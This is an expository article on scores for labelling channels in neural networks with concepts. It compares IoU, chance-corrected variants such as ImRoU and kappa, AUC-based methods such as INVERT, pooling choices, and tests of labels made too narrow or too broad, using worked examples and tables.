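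The number of parts without a detector also depends on how heavily false alarms are penalised. By AP, 34 of the 105 parts have a detector, but 71 do if the channels only have to find more than half of a part's instances. Many parts therefore have channels that respond to them but also to much else, and a small concept gets a low IoU in this situation. When people looked at the ten images with the highest activations for each channel and object, they recognised 59 parts. Only 24 of these were among the 34, so people recognised 35 parts that AP had missed. But these images show only a channel's highest activations, and a channel that responds consistently in them may not do so at lower activations.

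Another possibility is that a layer represents small concepts well, but in combinations of channels. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, trained detectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes on weighted sums of all the channels in a layer. Fong and Vedaldi had reported average IoUs below 0.05 for parts with this approach, and Schwalbe points out that a detector can score that high by marking every pixel. Schwalbe's detectors did considerably better with a different loss function and optimiser, so the networks already contained information that the earlier training had failed to extract.

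Schwalbe sorted the people in the test images by apparent height into three groups and compared the detectors' scores between groups. The differences were no larger than she expected from IoU's heavier penalty on small objects. Detectors trained on one group alone were sometimes worse than those trained on everyone, which suggests that the networks represent near and distant legs in much the same way. However, a network could represent hands of all sizes alike and still represent them poorly. Hands and feet scored low in AlexNet and VGG16, but higher in Mask R-CNN, a larger network trained to detect objects. Schwalbe suspects that imprecise annotations and the effect of low resolution on IoU contributed to the low scores, so they don't establish that the networks represent hands poorly. Even a good score for a combination of channels would not show whether any single channel detects hands.

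## Subtracting the overlap expected by chance

A large concept overlaps almost any channel to some extent, so a natural correction is to calculate the overlap expected by chance and subtract it. *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas* (Harth, 2022) proposed a score that does this within each image. Older statistical corrections, such as Cohen's kappa, treat the dataset as a whole. The two approaches use different definitions of chance, so they remove different parts of the bias.

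### Scene labels for local channels

Harth labelled the 512 channels in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using Mu and Andreas's search for the combination of three concepts with the highest IoU. More than half of the concepts in the labels were scenes, such as "highway", which apply to an entire image. Only 52 labels contained no scenes, and 118 contained only scenes.

The channels are active on small parts of images. Each mask covers 0.5% of the dataset and a channel is inactive in about 95% of images, so in the rest it is active at an average of about 4.5 of the 49 map locations. Channels with three scenes in their label differed only slightly from those with none.

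Scene labels do well because it doesn't matter where in the image the channel is active. Suppose a channel is active on 4.5 of the 49 locations in every highway image, on the road signs, and nowhere else. Its IoU with "highway" is 4.5/49 = 0.09, more than the average of 0.059 that Mu and Andreas found for the best single concept. If the activity moved to random places in the same images, the score would stay the same. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* also found that Network Dissection gave most channels scene labels, and that these labels overlapped only sparsely with the activity.

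### The ImRoU score

Harth's alternative is ImRoU, for "Intersection minus Random Intersection over Union". The random intersection is the average overlap that would result from scattering the label's locations at random over the image. If *M*(*x*) is the activation mask in image *x*, *L*(*x*) the label's mask and |*x*| the number of locations, then

$$\mathrm{ImRoU}_r=\frac{\sum_x\left(|M(x)\cap L(x)|-r\,\frac{|M(x)|\,|L(x)|}{|x|}\right)}{\sum_x|M(x)\cup L(x)|}$$

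The constant *r* sets how much of the random intersection to subtract. In Harth's example, a channel is active on 14 of an image's 49 locations, the label covers 21, and they share 7. The random intersection is 14 × 21/49 = 6, so the overlap is only slightly above chance. With *r* = 0.75, the numerator is 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. The union is 28, so for this image alone the IoU is 7/28 = 0.25 and the ImRoU is 2.5/28 ≈ 0.09.

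Harth then divides the score by the highest score any label could get for the channel's mask, which is the score of a label identical to the mask. In the example, this maximum is (14 − 3)/14 = 0.79, so the division raises the score from 0.09 to 0.11. The divisor is the same for all of a channel's labels, so it doesn't affect their order.

With *r* = 1, every scene label would score 0, because the label covers the whole image and so the real and random intersections both equal the number of active locations. Even a channel that was active at every location in every highway image and nowhere else would score 0 for "highway". Harth considered this undesirable and chose *r* = 0.75, without explaining why 0.75 is better than, for example, 0.5.

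The choice matters because the subtraction leaves a scene label with a fraction 1 − *r* of its IoU before the final division. With *r* = 0.75, a scene's IoU of 0.08 drops to 0.02, so a very small object can score higher with an IoU only slightly above 0.02. With *r* = 0.5, the object would need an IoU of about 0.04.

Harth also tested a search with three additional operators. WITH keeps a concept only in images that also contain a second one, CLOSE TO requires the second concept to be within two locations, and EXPAND widens a concept's outline. The table gives the number of labels by how many scenes they contain:

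| Operators | Score maximised | No scene | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, AND NOT | IoU | 52 | 146 | 196 | 118 |
| AND, OR, AND NOT | ImRoU | 331 | 153 | 23 | 5 |
| With the additional three | IoU | 120 | 197 | 136 | 59 |
| With the additional three | ImRoU | 398 | 100 | 14 | 0 |

With the standard operators, ImRoU reduces the share of concepts that are scenes from 58% to 14%. Adding the new operators while still maximising IoU reduces it to 42%. Harth suggests that better descriptions may lead the search to choose fewer scene labels, even without a penalty. This seems plausible, since "chair WITH table" can depend on information about the whole image without covering all of it.

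### What ImRoU corrects

ImRoU penalises concepts for their size within an image but hardly for their frequency. The ice rink and the door handle from the first section both cover 0.5% of the dataset, but rinks fill half of a few images and handles fill 1% of many. A channel that detects either one with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has an IoU of 0.08. With *r* = 0.75, ImRoU before the final division is 0.05 for the rink and 0.08 for the handle. Scoring equally skilled channels differently is defensible if the aim is to reward them for locating a concept, because it is easy to guess the location of something that fills half the image.

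The chance level over the whole dataset still varies with concept size as much as before. If a channel is unrelated to a concept, the real and random intersections are equal on average, so subtracting three quarters of the random intersection from the real one leaves a quarter of IoU's chance level. This reduction is the same for every concept, so a concept that covers 20% of the dataset still scores about six times as high by chance as one that covers 0.1%.

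Small concepts gain little in absolute terms because IoU's ceiling still limits them. Before the final division, ImRoU can't be higher than IoU. Harth makes matters worse for small concepts by shrinking the annotations to 7 by 7 instead of enlarging the activation map. It counts a concept as present at a location only if the concept covers at least 100 of the 256 pixels there, so an object of 99 pixels disappears, as does one of 396 pixels split evenly among four locations.

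Harth also asked two people to do the algorithm's task. Each studied two channels, trained for 40 minutes, and then marked where they expected activity in 60 new images. They beat the algorithm on all four channels, with ImRoU scores about 27% higher on average. Their descriptions included "where you would sit on a bed", which no combination of Broden's concepts expresses well. This suggests that low scores are partly due to a limited vocabulary, though two people and four channels are a very small sample. The study can't show that ImRoU is a better measure than IoU, because it measured success with ImRoU and the participants saw their scores while practising.

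The choice of images strongly affects the score. When Harth retrained the algorithm only on images in which the channel was active somewhere, its average ImRoU rose from 0.089 to 0.158.

### Kappa and the corrected IoU

The usual correction in statistics subtracts a score's expected value and then rescales the result so that the maximum is 1 again:

$$S_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{S-E(S)}{S_{\max}-E(S)}$$

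Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced the best-known example, kappa, for measuring how far two raters agree. For a channel and a concept, the raw agreement is the share of locations that lie in both masks or in neither. With the coverages *a* and *p* and the overlap *i* from before, the correction gives

$$\kappa=\frac{2(i-ap)}{a+p-2ap}$$

Warrens shows that correcting the Dice coefficient leads to the same formula. This fits a broader finding by Albatineh, Niewiadomska-Bugaj and Mihalko in *On Similarity Indices and Correction for Chance Agreement* (2006). They compared 22 indices of how similar two groupings of the same data are, and found that the indices' values became similar, and in some cases identical, after correction.

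IoU needs its own calculation because it isn't linear in the overlap. *Correcting Jaccard and other similarity indices for chance agreement in cluster analysis* (Albatineh and Niewiadomska-Bugaj, 2011) addresses this problem for groupings. For masks, the chance level that Chung and colleagues proved for independent locations can be put into the general formula, with a maximum of 1.

Here are the results for the three equally skilled channels, together with Loevinger's *H*:

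| Concept coverage | IoU | Kappa | Corrected IoU | Loevinger's *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.89 |

Kappa and the corrected IoU barely reduce the gap in scores between rare and common concepts. In a dataset of a million locations, the channel for the rarest concept has 900 hits, of which about 51 are expected by chance. Subtracting those 51 hardly changes the score, which is low because the denominator still includes 49,950 false alarms.

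*H* nearly equalises the three scores. It is kappa divided by the highest kappa that the two coverages allow. Cohen also considered this variant, according to *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026). But *H* has the defect described earlier, that nested masks always score 1.

Correction for chance is much more useful when a method searches for the best threshold. An always-active mask gets 0 for every concept, whereas its IoU equals the concept's coverage. For the channel from the earlier sections whose concept covers 30% of the dataset, both corrected scores choose the high threshold:

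| Threshold | IoU | Kappa | Corrected IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Always active | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Kappa still tends to give weak channels large labels. Unrelated concepts all score 0 on average, but a slight preference raises the score more when the concept is large. For the earlier channel that is active twice as often on a concept as overall, kappa is 0.0099 if the concept covers 20% of the dataset and 0.0017 if it covers 0.1%. Both values are almost the same as the IoU. The larger label is arguably the better description, since it applies to 40% of the channel's activity and the smaller one to 0.2%.

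*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) uses a corrected Jaccard index to score answers that are sets of words. According to the paper, the correction allows meaningful comparison between questions with different numbers of correct variants. This holds for random guesses, which score about 0 on every question. For answers better than chance, equal skill can still produce unequal scores, as with the three channels.

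The result also depends on the model of chance. Kappa holds both coverages fixed and subtracts the agreement expected if the two masks were unrelated. Scott's pi, an older, related index, assumes that both sets of ratings come from the same distribution, so it calculates chance agreement from the average of the two coverages. That makes sense for two interchangeable raters but not for a channel and a concept, whose coverages need not be equal. With an activation mask of 0.5%, an unrelated channel would get a pi of −0.10 for a concept that covers 20% of the dataset and −0.001 for one that covers 0.1%. The chance level would again depend on concept size, this time in favour of the small concept. Lippitt and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen model can even produce a "corrected" index that is never positive.

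### Testing a low score against shuffled masks

Subtracting the average chance score does not show how much chance scores vary around it. Chung and colleagues provide a significance test that accounts for this variation, with an approximate formula for large samples. Suppose the channel and the concept each cover 0.5% of the dataset, so the chance level is 0.0025. With 10 million independent locations, the standard deviation of the chance score is about 0.00016, and an IoU of 0.003 would be significant. But neighbouring locations are far from independent. If each of 60,000 images counted as one independent location, the standard deviation would be about 0.002, and an IoU of 0.003 would not be significant.

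A permutation test can avoid this problem by moving whole masks instead of single locations:

1. Compute the channel's IoU with the concept.
2. Keep each image's activation mask intact, but pair it with the concept mask of a randomly chosen image.
3. Compute the IoU again, and repeat the shuffle 1,000 times.
4. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one.

If only 3 of the 1,000 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffle preserves the size, shape, position and frequency of both masks, so each concept's baseline matches its size. A channel that is always active near the top of the image will also overlap "sky" in the shuffled pairs, so the test will correctly count that overlap as accidental. In Broden, the shuffle should stay within each of the five source collections. Otherwise, a channel that responds more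 to texture photographs in general would seem related to every texture.

A second test moves the activity to random places within its own image, to check whether the channel is active where the concept is in that image. The average overlap under this shuffle is ImRoU's random intersection. A channel active at random places in highway images would pass the first test for "highway" but fail the second. Any channel would fail the second test for a scene label, because the label covers the whole image and moving the activity within the image can't change the overlap.

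Finding a channel's label means testing it against every concept, so at the usual 5% significance level, an unrelated channel would pass for about 60 of Broden's 1,197 concepts. To allow for this, one can record the highest IoU over all concepts in each shuffle and compare the channel's real best score with those maxima. However, large concepts have higher IoUs by chance, which may raise the maxima above what a small concept can reach. It is fairer to rank each concept's IoU among its own shuffled values first, and then compare the best ranks.

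Significance is also a poor guide to which label is best. Suppose the earlier channel, which is active twice as often on a concept as overall, is measured at 60,000 independent locations. For the concept that covers 20%, chance predicts 60 shared locations with a standard deviation of about 7, and the channel has 120. For the concept that covers 0.1%, chance predicts 0.3 and the channel has 0.6 on average, a difference no test could distinguish from chance. Choosing labels by significance would therefore still favour large concepts. Harth also observes that matches in Network Dissection easily reach statistical significance but are usually mild.

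As a different baseline, Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's channels, replacing them with random mixtures of one another, and the match with concepts became weaker. Freiesleben accepts this as evidence that the original match is not random. Concept size is unlikely to explain the drop if each mixture gets its own threshold, because the mixtures then cover the same share of the dataset as the original channels and are scored against the same concepts. But the comparison is between whole layers, so it can't show whether one channel's IoU of 0.05 with "hair" is higher than expected by chance.

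Other channels can also serve as a baseline for a single match. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which studies neurons in models for tabular data, ranks all neurons by how much information each carries about a given concept. The smaller the share of neurons that do at least as well as a given neuron, the more surprising its match. All neurons are compared on the same concept, so the concept's frequency can't give one neuron an advantage over another. The paper then calculates how much of the total surprise of a neuron's matches comes from each concept, and tests that share against the assumption that no neuron is selective for any concept. Applied to image channels, this approach would let a hair channel stand out even if its IoU were only 0.05, as long as the other channels scored lower. No channel would be labeled with a concept that every channel detected equally well.

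## Ranking inputs by activation: area under the ROC curve

IoU and its corrected versions compare two masks, so they need an activation threshold, and the concept's coverage enters the formula. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses neither. It is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the channel more than a random input without it. (Losch and colleagues' AUiC has a similar name but is a different quantity.)

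Suppose three images show a dog and four don't, and a channel has these activations:

| Images | Activations |
|---|---|
| With a dog | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Without a dog | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a dog image with a non-dog image. The dog image at 0.9 scores higher than all four non-dog images, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two, so the AUC is 9/12 = 0.75.

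The name comes from another way to compute the same number. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold drops from the highest activation to the lowest. Each dog image that passes the threshold moves the curve up by 1/3, and each non-dog image moves it right by 1/4. The area under the curve is 0.75.

The ROC curve uses only hit rates and false-alarm rates, so AUC meets the equal-skill requirement. If a channel is unrelated to a concept, its activations have the same distribution whether or not the concept is present. An image with the concept is then as likely to have the higher activation as an image without it, so the expected AUC is 0.5 at any concept frequency. A channel that ranks every image with the concept above every image without it scores 1, however many images contain the concept. AUC needs no activation threshold because it depends only on the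 order of the activations.

### How INVERT labels a channel

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, introduced a labelling method based on AUC, which they call INVERT. It works as follows:

1. Reduce the channel's activation map for each image to one number, by default the average over all locations.
2. Sort the images into those with the concept and those without it, using labels for whole images instead of masks.
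3. Compute the AUC for every concept and name the channel after the highest.
4. Test whether activations with and without the concept differ more than chance would explain.

Like Mu and Andreas's method, INVERT can also search for combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT.

Most of the experiments use ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Bykov and colleagues added 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy.

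The formula counts a pair only if the image with the concept has the strictly higher activation, so ties count as losses and can push an unrelated channel's score below the chance level of 0.5. If an unrelated channel outputs exactly 0 for 80% of images both with and without the concept, 64% of pairs are ties and the channel scores 0.18. Giving ties half a point, as Oikarinen and colleagues do, restores the score to 0.5.

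The significance test in the last step is the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic is the number of pairs won. For an unrelated channel, with *n*₁ images showing the concept and *n*₀ not showing it, the standard deviation of the AUC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_0+n_1+1}{12\,n_0\,n_1}}$$

The standard deviation of AUC under chance is 0.041 for a class with 50 of the 50,000 images and 0.004 for a category with 5,000. Frequency thus changes the spread of chance scores but not their average. The best of 1,000 unrelated 50-image classes would reach about 0.63 by luck, while a common category would stay close to 0.5. As with the shuffled masks, a search over many concepts also produces accidental passes, here about seven of the 1,473 concepts at *p* < 0.005. An AUC of 0.9 for a single 50-image class is hard to attribute to luck, because it lies almost ten standard deviations above chance.

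A high AUC can come from something other than the concept. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) tested labels by comparing synthetic pictures of each concept, typically 50, with ordinary photographs. For output neurons of four classifiers, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49. But the standard deviation for random labels was 0.21 to 0.23, five times what 50 independent images would give. Pictures of one thing resemble one another in many ways, so a channel that responds to blue backgrounds, for example, would rank nearly all pictures of submarines high.

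INVERT works well for small, rare concepts. When Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the dataset, one channel's label changed from "African chameleon" to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. If a watermark fills a tenth of the picture, Chinese text covers about 0.01% of the dataset, and no channel with a 0.5% activation mask could reach an IoU of 0.04 with it.

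### Output neurons with known labels

For a network's output neurons, the training task determines the right label. Bykov and colleagues used this to compare INVERT with Network Dissection on two networks that locate and outline objects and three that classify whole images:

| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | outlining objects | 95.06% correct | 98.77% correct |
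| FCN | outlining objects | 95.24% | 95.24% |
| ResNet18 | classification | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogleNet | classification | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet161 | classification | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The gap is very large for the classifiers and almost absent for the other two networks. (The percentages for Mask R-CNN are consistent with 77 and 80 correct labels out of 81, a difference of three neurons.) Network Dissection had real activation maps and real object masks for these two networks, but neither for the classifiers. ImageNet has no masks for its photographs, so Bykov and colleagues made them from bounding boxes, and a classifier's output neuron gives one number per image, with no location.

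An output neuron's single activation for an image presumably has to apply to every location, so the activation mask contains either the entire image or none of it. The test used 20,000 images, about 20 per class, of which Network Dissection's standard threshold selects the top 100. If an output neuron ranks all 20 images of its own class first, and the boxes fill 30% of each image, the overlap is 20 × 0.3 = 6 image areas and the union is 100, for an IoU of 0.06. If the top 100 also include 12 of the 20 images of a similar class, whose boxes fill 60% of each image, that class scores 7.2/104.8 = 0.069. The similar class therefore scores higher, although the neuron ranks its own class perfectly.

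So the experiment varies more than the score. It also compares image labels with boxes, and using no threshold with using one that selects five times too many images. Oikarinen and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, in which both scores use the same labels. They scored every pair of neuron and concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is the best result. They chose the activation threshold for IoU on a separate 5% of the neurons.

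| Neurons | IoU | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.999 | 0.942 |
| ViT-B-16, with broader categories added | 0.876 | 0.812 |
| ResNet-18, 365 kinds of scene | 0.964 | 0.893 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 common tokens | 0.957 | 0.728 |
| GPT-2 XL, 500 common tokens | 0.988 | 0.848 |
| Network trained on 112 bird attributes | 0.639 | 0.896 |
| Detectors for the same attributes, trained on CLIP's output | 0.279 | 0.375 |

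With image labels and a suitable threshold, IoU identifies ImageNet classes almost perfectly and does better than AUC. The metric alone therefore can't explain INVERT's large lead on classifiers, most of which probably comes from the boxes and the fixed threshold. However, the two studies measure slightly different things. INVERT's accuracy requires only that each neuron's own class rank first for that neuron, while the other study's measure also compares scores between neurons.

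AUC performs best on the bird attributes, such as wing colour, which each occur in at least 5% of the images, whereas an ImageNet class occurs in 0.1%. AUC probably does worse on rare concepts because choosing a nearly correct label barely lowers the score. If a neuron for huskies ranks malamutes just below huskies and above everything else, the wrong label "malamute" gets an AUC of about 0.999. A correct label for a slightly less reliable neuron will score lower.

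### From area to frequency

AUC removes the penalty on rare concepts, but it also does not reflect the false alarms that come with rarity. If a channel has only two activation values and ties count half, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. This is 0.925 for all three channels in the equal-skill example, but their precision falls from 0.89 to 0.15 to 0.02 as the concept gets rarer.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons because at least 80% of the images of each neuron's concept activated it. Of these neurons, 29 also passed a Mann–Whitney test. The neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active for 95% of images with snowy mountains and 53% of images without them. If 1% of the images in a dataset show snowy mountains, fewer than 2% of the images that activate this neuron will show them.

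The choice of label also changes. If classes A and B have no images in common, the AUC of "A OR B" is almost exactly the average of their AUCs, weighted by their numbers of images. The small difference arises because the images of B no longer count against A, which changes the result by at most about 0.001 for an ImageNet class. The average can't exceed the larger of the two AUCs, so the best single class nearly always scores higher than every union. A channel that responds to trucks of all kinds will therefore be labeled with the kind it responds to most.

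Bykov and colleagues observed this in 50 random neurons from each of four networks. The highest AUC typically went to one individual class. They call the pattern a tradeoff between simplicity and precision, and their remedy is a minimum concept fraction: the search may only consider labels that apply to at least a given share of the images. One neuron in ResNet18, number 88, gets these labels as the minimum rises:

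| Label | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

Each label's precision can be roughly estimated by assuming that activations with and without the concept follow normal curves of equal width. At the threshold that catches half of the concept's images, precision is about 19% for the first label, 14% for the second and 8% for the third. By this estimate, most images above the threshold lack the concept, and the broad label isn't more precise than the narrow one. The broad label applies to more of the images that activate the neuron, but also to many that don't.

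The minimum has no principled value. Bykov and colleagues use 0.2%, 0.35%, 0.5% and 1% in different places, and the label changes with the choice. An ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images, so a minimum of 0.2% rules out every individual class, even as the label for a neuron that detects that class. In Broden, the same minimum would exclude the average scene, which occurs in about 0.06% of the images, but keep the average object, at about 0.8%. The minimum therefore brings back a bias against rare concepts.

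Without a minimum, overlapping concepts make matters worse, because AND can produce labels that are rarer than any of their parts. When a label applies to a single image, its AUC is the share of other images that rank below it, so a combination found only in the channel's top image scores exactly 1. This probably explains a jump in a comparison that Bykov and colleagues made on part of Broden, for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes:

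| Label chosen by | Concepts in label | Average AUC | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 | 0.896 | 0.006 |
| AUC | 2 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.837 | 0.058 |
| IoU | 2 | 0.831 | 0.076 |

A second concept raises the average AUC almost to its maximum and cuts the IoU to a third. Bykov and colleagues conclude that maximising AUC indirectly maximises IoU, since the labels do better than random ones. That conclusion seems too strong, because the average IoU is 0.006 and an unrelated label can be expected to reach up to 0.005.

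One layer earlier, the labels chosen by IoU have an average AUC of 0.555, so they hardly help predict which images have a high average activation.

### Pooling and the size of the object

AUC is independent of coverage, but INVERT applies it to one number per image, and the size of an object can affect that number. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 at the one location that shows a door handle and 0 at the other 48. The average is 0.20. An image without a handle, where the activation is 0.3 everywhere, has an average of 0.30 and ranks higher. If the maximum is used instead, the values are 10 and 0.3, and the image with the handle ranks higher.

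In a simple model, the background activations at 49 locations are independent and follow a normal curve, and the object raises the activations at its own locations by a fixed number of standard deviations. The AUC is then:

| Locations with the object | Increase (standard deviations) | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
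| 25 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The first three rows describe a channel that responds equally strongly to objects of three sizes. With average pooling, its AUC ranges from 0.62 to 1.00, so average pooling reintroduces the dependence on concept size. Max pooling reduces this effect but does not remove it, because a larger object has more chances to produce a high value. Max pooling does badly in the last row, where a weak response over a large area raises the average but not the maximum.

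Max pooling also accumulates false alarms. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, studied features that are either present or absent at each of *P* locations. If the probability at each location is *α* and the locations are independent, the feature is present somewhere in the image with probability

$$1-(1-\alpha)^P$$

With 49 locations, 92% of images without the concept contain at least one false alarm if the false-alarm rate is 5% per location, but only 5% do if the rate is 0.1%. Consistent with this, Boureau and colleagues found that max pooling suits rarely active features. They acknowledge that neighbouring locations are far from independent, and false alarms that cluster in patches would affect fewer images.

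A compromise worked best in their own experiments. They applied the formula to the average activity, treating *P* as a number to tune, and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier was 42.0% accurate on a set of 101 object categories, compared with 32.4% for average pooling and 32.7% for max pooling with the best group size. INVERT could use a similar compromise, but *P* would be one more setting that favours some object sizes over others.

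*Needles in Haystacks* (Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues, 2019) varied object size directly. It trained networks to detect whether a picture full of handwritten digits contained a 3, and enlarged the picture to reduce the share the digit filled from 19% to 0.075%. All the pooling methods did about equally well with large digits, and max pooling did best with small ones. On microscope images of tissue, however, average pooling and a learned weighted average were best for the smallest lesions, possibly because there were few lesions to train on. These networks learned their features together with the pooling, so the results are only indirect evidence about labelling a channel in an already trained network.

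Bykov and colleagues switched to max pooling for the two networks that outline objects. The choice of pooling may matter less on ImageNet than on Broden, because the smallest objects in ImageNet cover about 1% of the image, according to Pawlowski and colleagues, while Broden contains many smaller ones.

Pooling can also produce labels that look contradictory. For one channel in ResNet18, the best label is "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC. Its IoU with "ocean" is 0, although ocean photographs are among those with the highest average activation. If "ocean" is a scene label, which covers the whole image, then no location in any ocean photograph reached the IoU threshold. The channel must then be moderately active over most of each ocean photograph and respond most strongly in other images. Each label describes a different part of the channel's behaviour, though Bykov and colleagues take the disagreement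 as a weakness of IoU.

### AUC over locations

Treating every location as an input avoids pooling. The AUC is then the probability that a random location on the concept has a higher activation than a random location off it. The rest of the image no longer dilutes a small object's activation, and a channel must respond in the right place, not just the right image, to score well.

The computation is manageable. AlexNet's fifth layer has about 10 million activation values per channel on Broden, and a concept that covers 0.1% of them forms 100 billion pairs with the background. But nobody has to compare the pairs one by one. One can sort the values once per channel, from lowest to highest, and add up the ranks *R* of the concept's locations:

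$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{R-n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1\,n_0}$$

In the dog example the ranks are 3, 5 and 7, so the AUC is (15 − 6)/12 = 0.75. At the 112-by-112 resolution used earlier, sorting would involve about 750 million values per channel, but counting them in a few thousand bins would give nearly the same AUC.

The larger drawback is that a location-level AUC needs annotated masks, which INVERT was designed to work without. It would also require replacing the Mann–Whitney test with the permutation test described earlier.

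The AUC would also be a weak measure of how closely a channel's activity follows a concept's outline. Suppose a concept covers 0.1% of the dataset, and a channel is active on all of it and on a surrounding area nine times as large. The IoU is 0.1, but the false-alarm rate is only 0.9%, so the AUC is above 0.99. Restricting the comparison to images that contain the concept would make it stricter, because it would include fewer easy background locations. But activity in all other images would then have no effect on the score, as in Fong and Vedaldi's version of IoU.

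### AUC in recent work

AUC is still used in 2026 to choose and check labels. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) assigns each neuron of a protein language model to the concept with the highest AUC. It also repeats the search with randomly sampled tokens (the units of a protein sequence) and records the best score for each neuron. This baseline accounts for the high scores that a search over many concepts can produce by chance, provided that the random samples are as small as the real concepts.

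Other studies use the test by Kopf and colleagues, which needs no annotated images. *LINE* (2026) applies it to labels written by a language model, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports a similar AUC for each neuron. The test uses average pooling, but for ImageNet networks the image generator is prompted for "a close up" of the concept. A door handle, for example, then fills much of the picture, which removes most of the disadvantage of small objects. The close-ups also change what the test measures, because a channel that recognises a handle in close-up may miss one on a distant door.

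Kopf and colleagues used the test to compare labelling methods, including INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, which relies on a model trained to match images with text. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50, INVERT's labels averaged 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect's averaged 0.95. In a vision transformer called DINO, INVERT's averaged 0.73 and CLIP-Dissect's averaged 0.95. They warn that the test may favour INVERT because INVERT chooses its labels by AUC.

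Some recent work on learned combinations of channels avoids AUC because it is insensitive to how rare a concept is, the same property that makes it attractive here. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the area under the precision–recall curve, because each category is rare compared with all the others together. That score is sensitive to the resulting large number of false positives, but its chance level equals the concept's frequency, so the baseline again differs between concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use the Dice coefficient, which they call F1. They found that a larger pool of candidates artificially raises the best match, so they subtract the score that an untrained system reaches with the same search.

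## Testing the scores with labels made too narrow or too broad

Under the exact-label requirement, a label that is too narrow or too broad should score lower than the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to check whether 18 scores behave this way. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of a concept's positive labels, as if "pet" had narrowed to "dog". The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many, as if "pet" had broadened to "animal".

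### How the tests work

For each neuron, Oikarinen and colleagues compute the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the correct label and again with the damaged one. A score passes if it drops by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones.

The real neurons come from eight settings:

- output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, some of them for broader categories, and of a scene classifier
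- hidden neurons of two networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on scenes
- neurons trained to detect 112 bird attributes, and linear detectors for the same attributes
- output neurons of two GPT-2 language models, for the 500 most common tokens

The simulated neurons are active exactly when their concept is present, and the concepts occur in 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of inputs.

Nobody knows the correct label of a hidden neuron, so Oikarinen and colleagues use the label with the highest IoU for these neurons. This gives IoU an advantage in two of the eight settings, because changing a label that already maximises IoU is likely to lower its IoU. The labels apply to whole images or tokens, not pixels, so the tests don't cover the effects of imprecise outlines and coarse activation maps.

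### Which scores pass

Because Oikarinen and colleagues take the neuron's activity as the truth, they call INVERT's AUC, which takes the concept as the truth, "inverse AUC". Their plain "AUC" measures how well the label separates active inputs from inactive ones. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, also has two versions. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which each score falls:

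| Score | Their name | Missing labels: real / simulated | Extra labels: real / simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | IoU | 93.6 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | pass |
| Dice | F1-score | 93.7 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | pass |
| Correlation | correlation | 99.4 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | pass |
| Cosine similarity | cosine | 99.5 / 100 | 99.3 / 100 | pass |
| AUPRC, activity as truth | AUPRC | 95.6 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 | pass |
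| AUPRC, concept as truth | inverse AUPRC | 99.2 / 100 | 95.6 / 89.5 | borderline |
| AUC, concept as truth | inverse AUC | 52.8 / 60 | 100 / 100 | fail |
| AUC, activity as truth | AUC | 95.0 / 100 | 59.2 / 60 | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 / 60 | 99.5 / 100 | fail |
| Hit rate | precision | 45.7 / 0 | 99.8 / 100 | fail |
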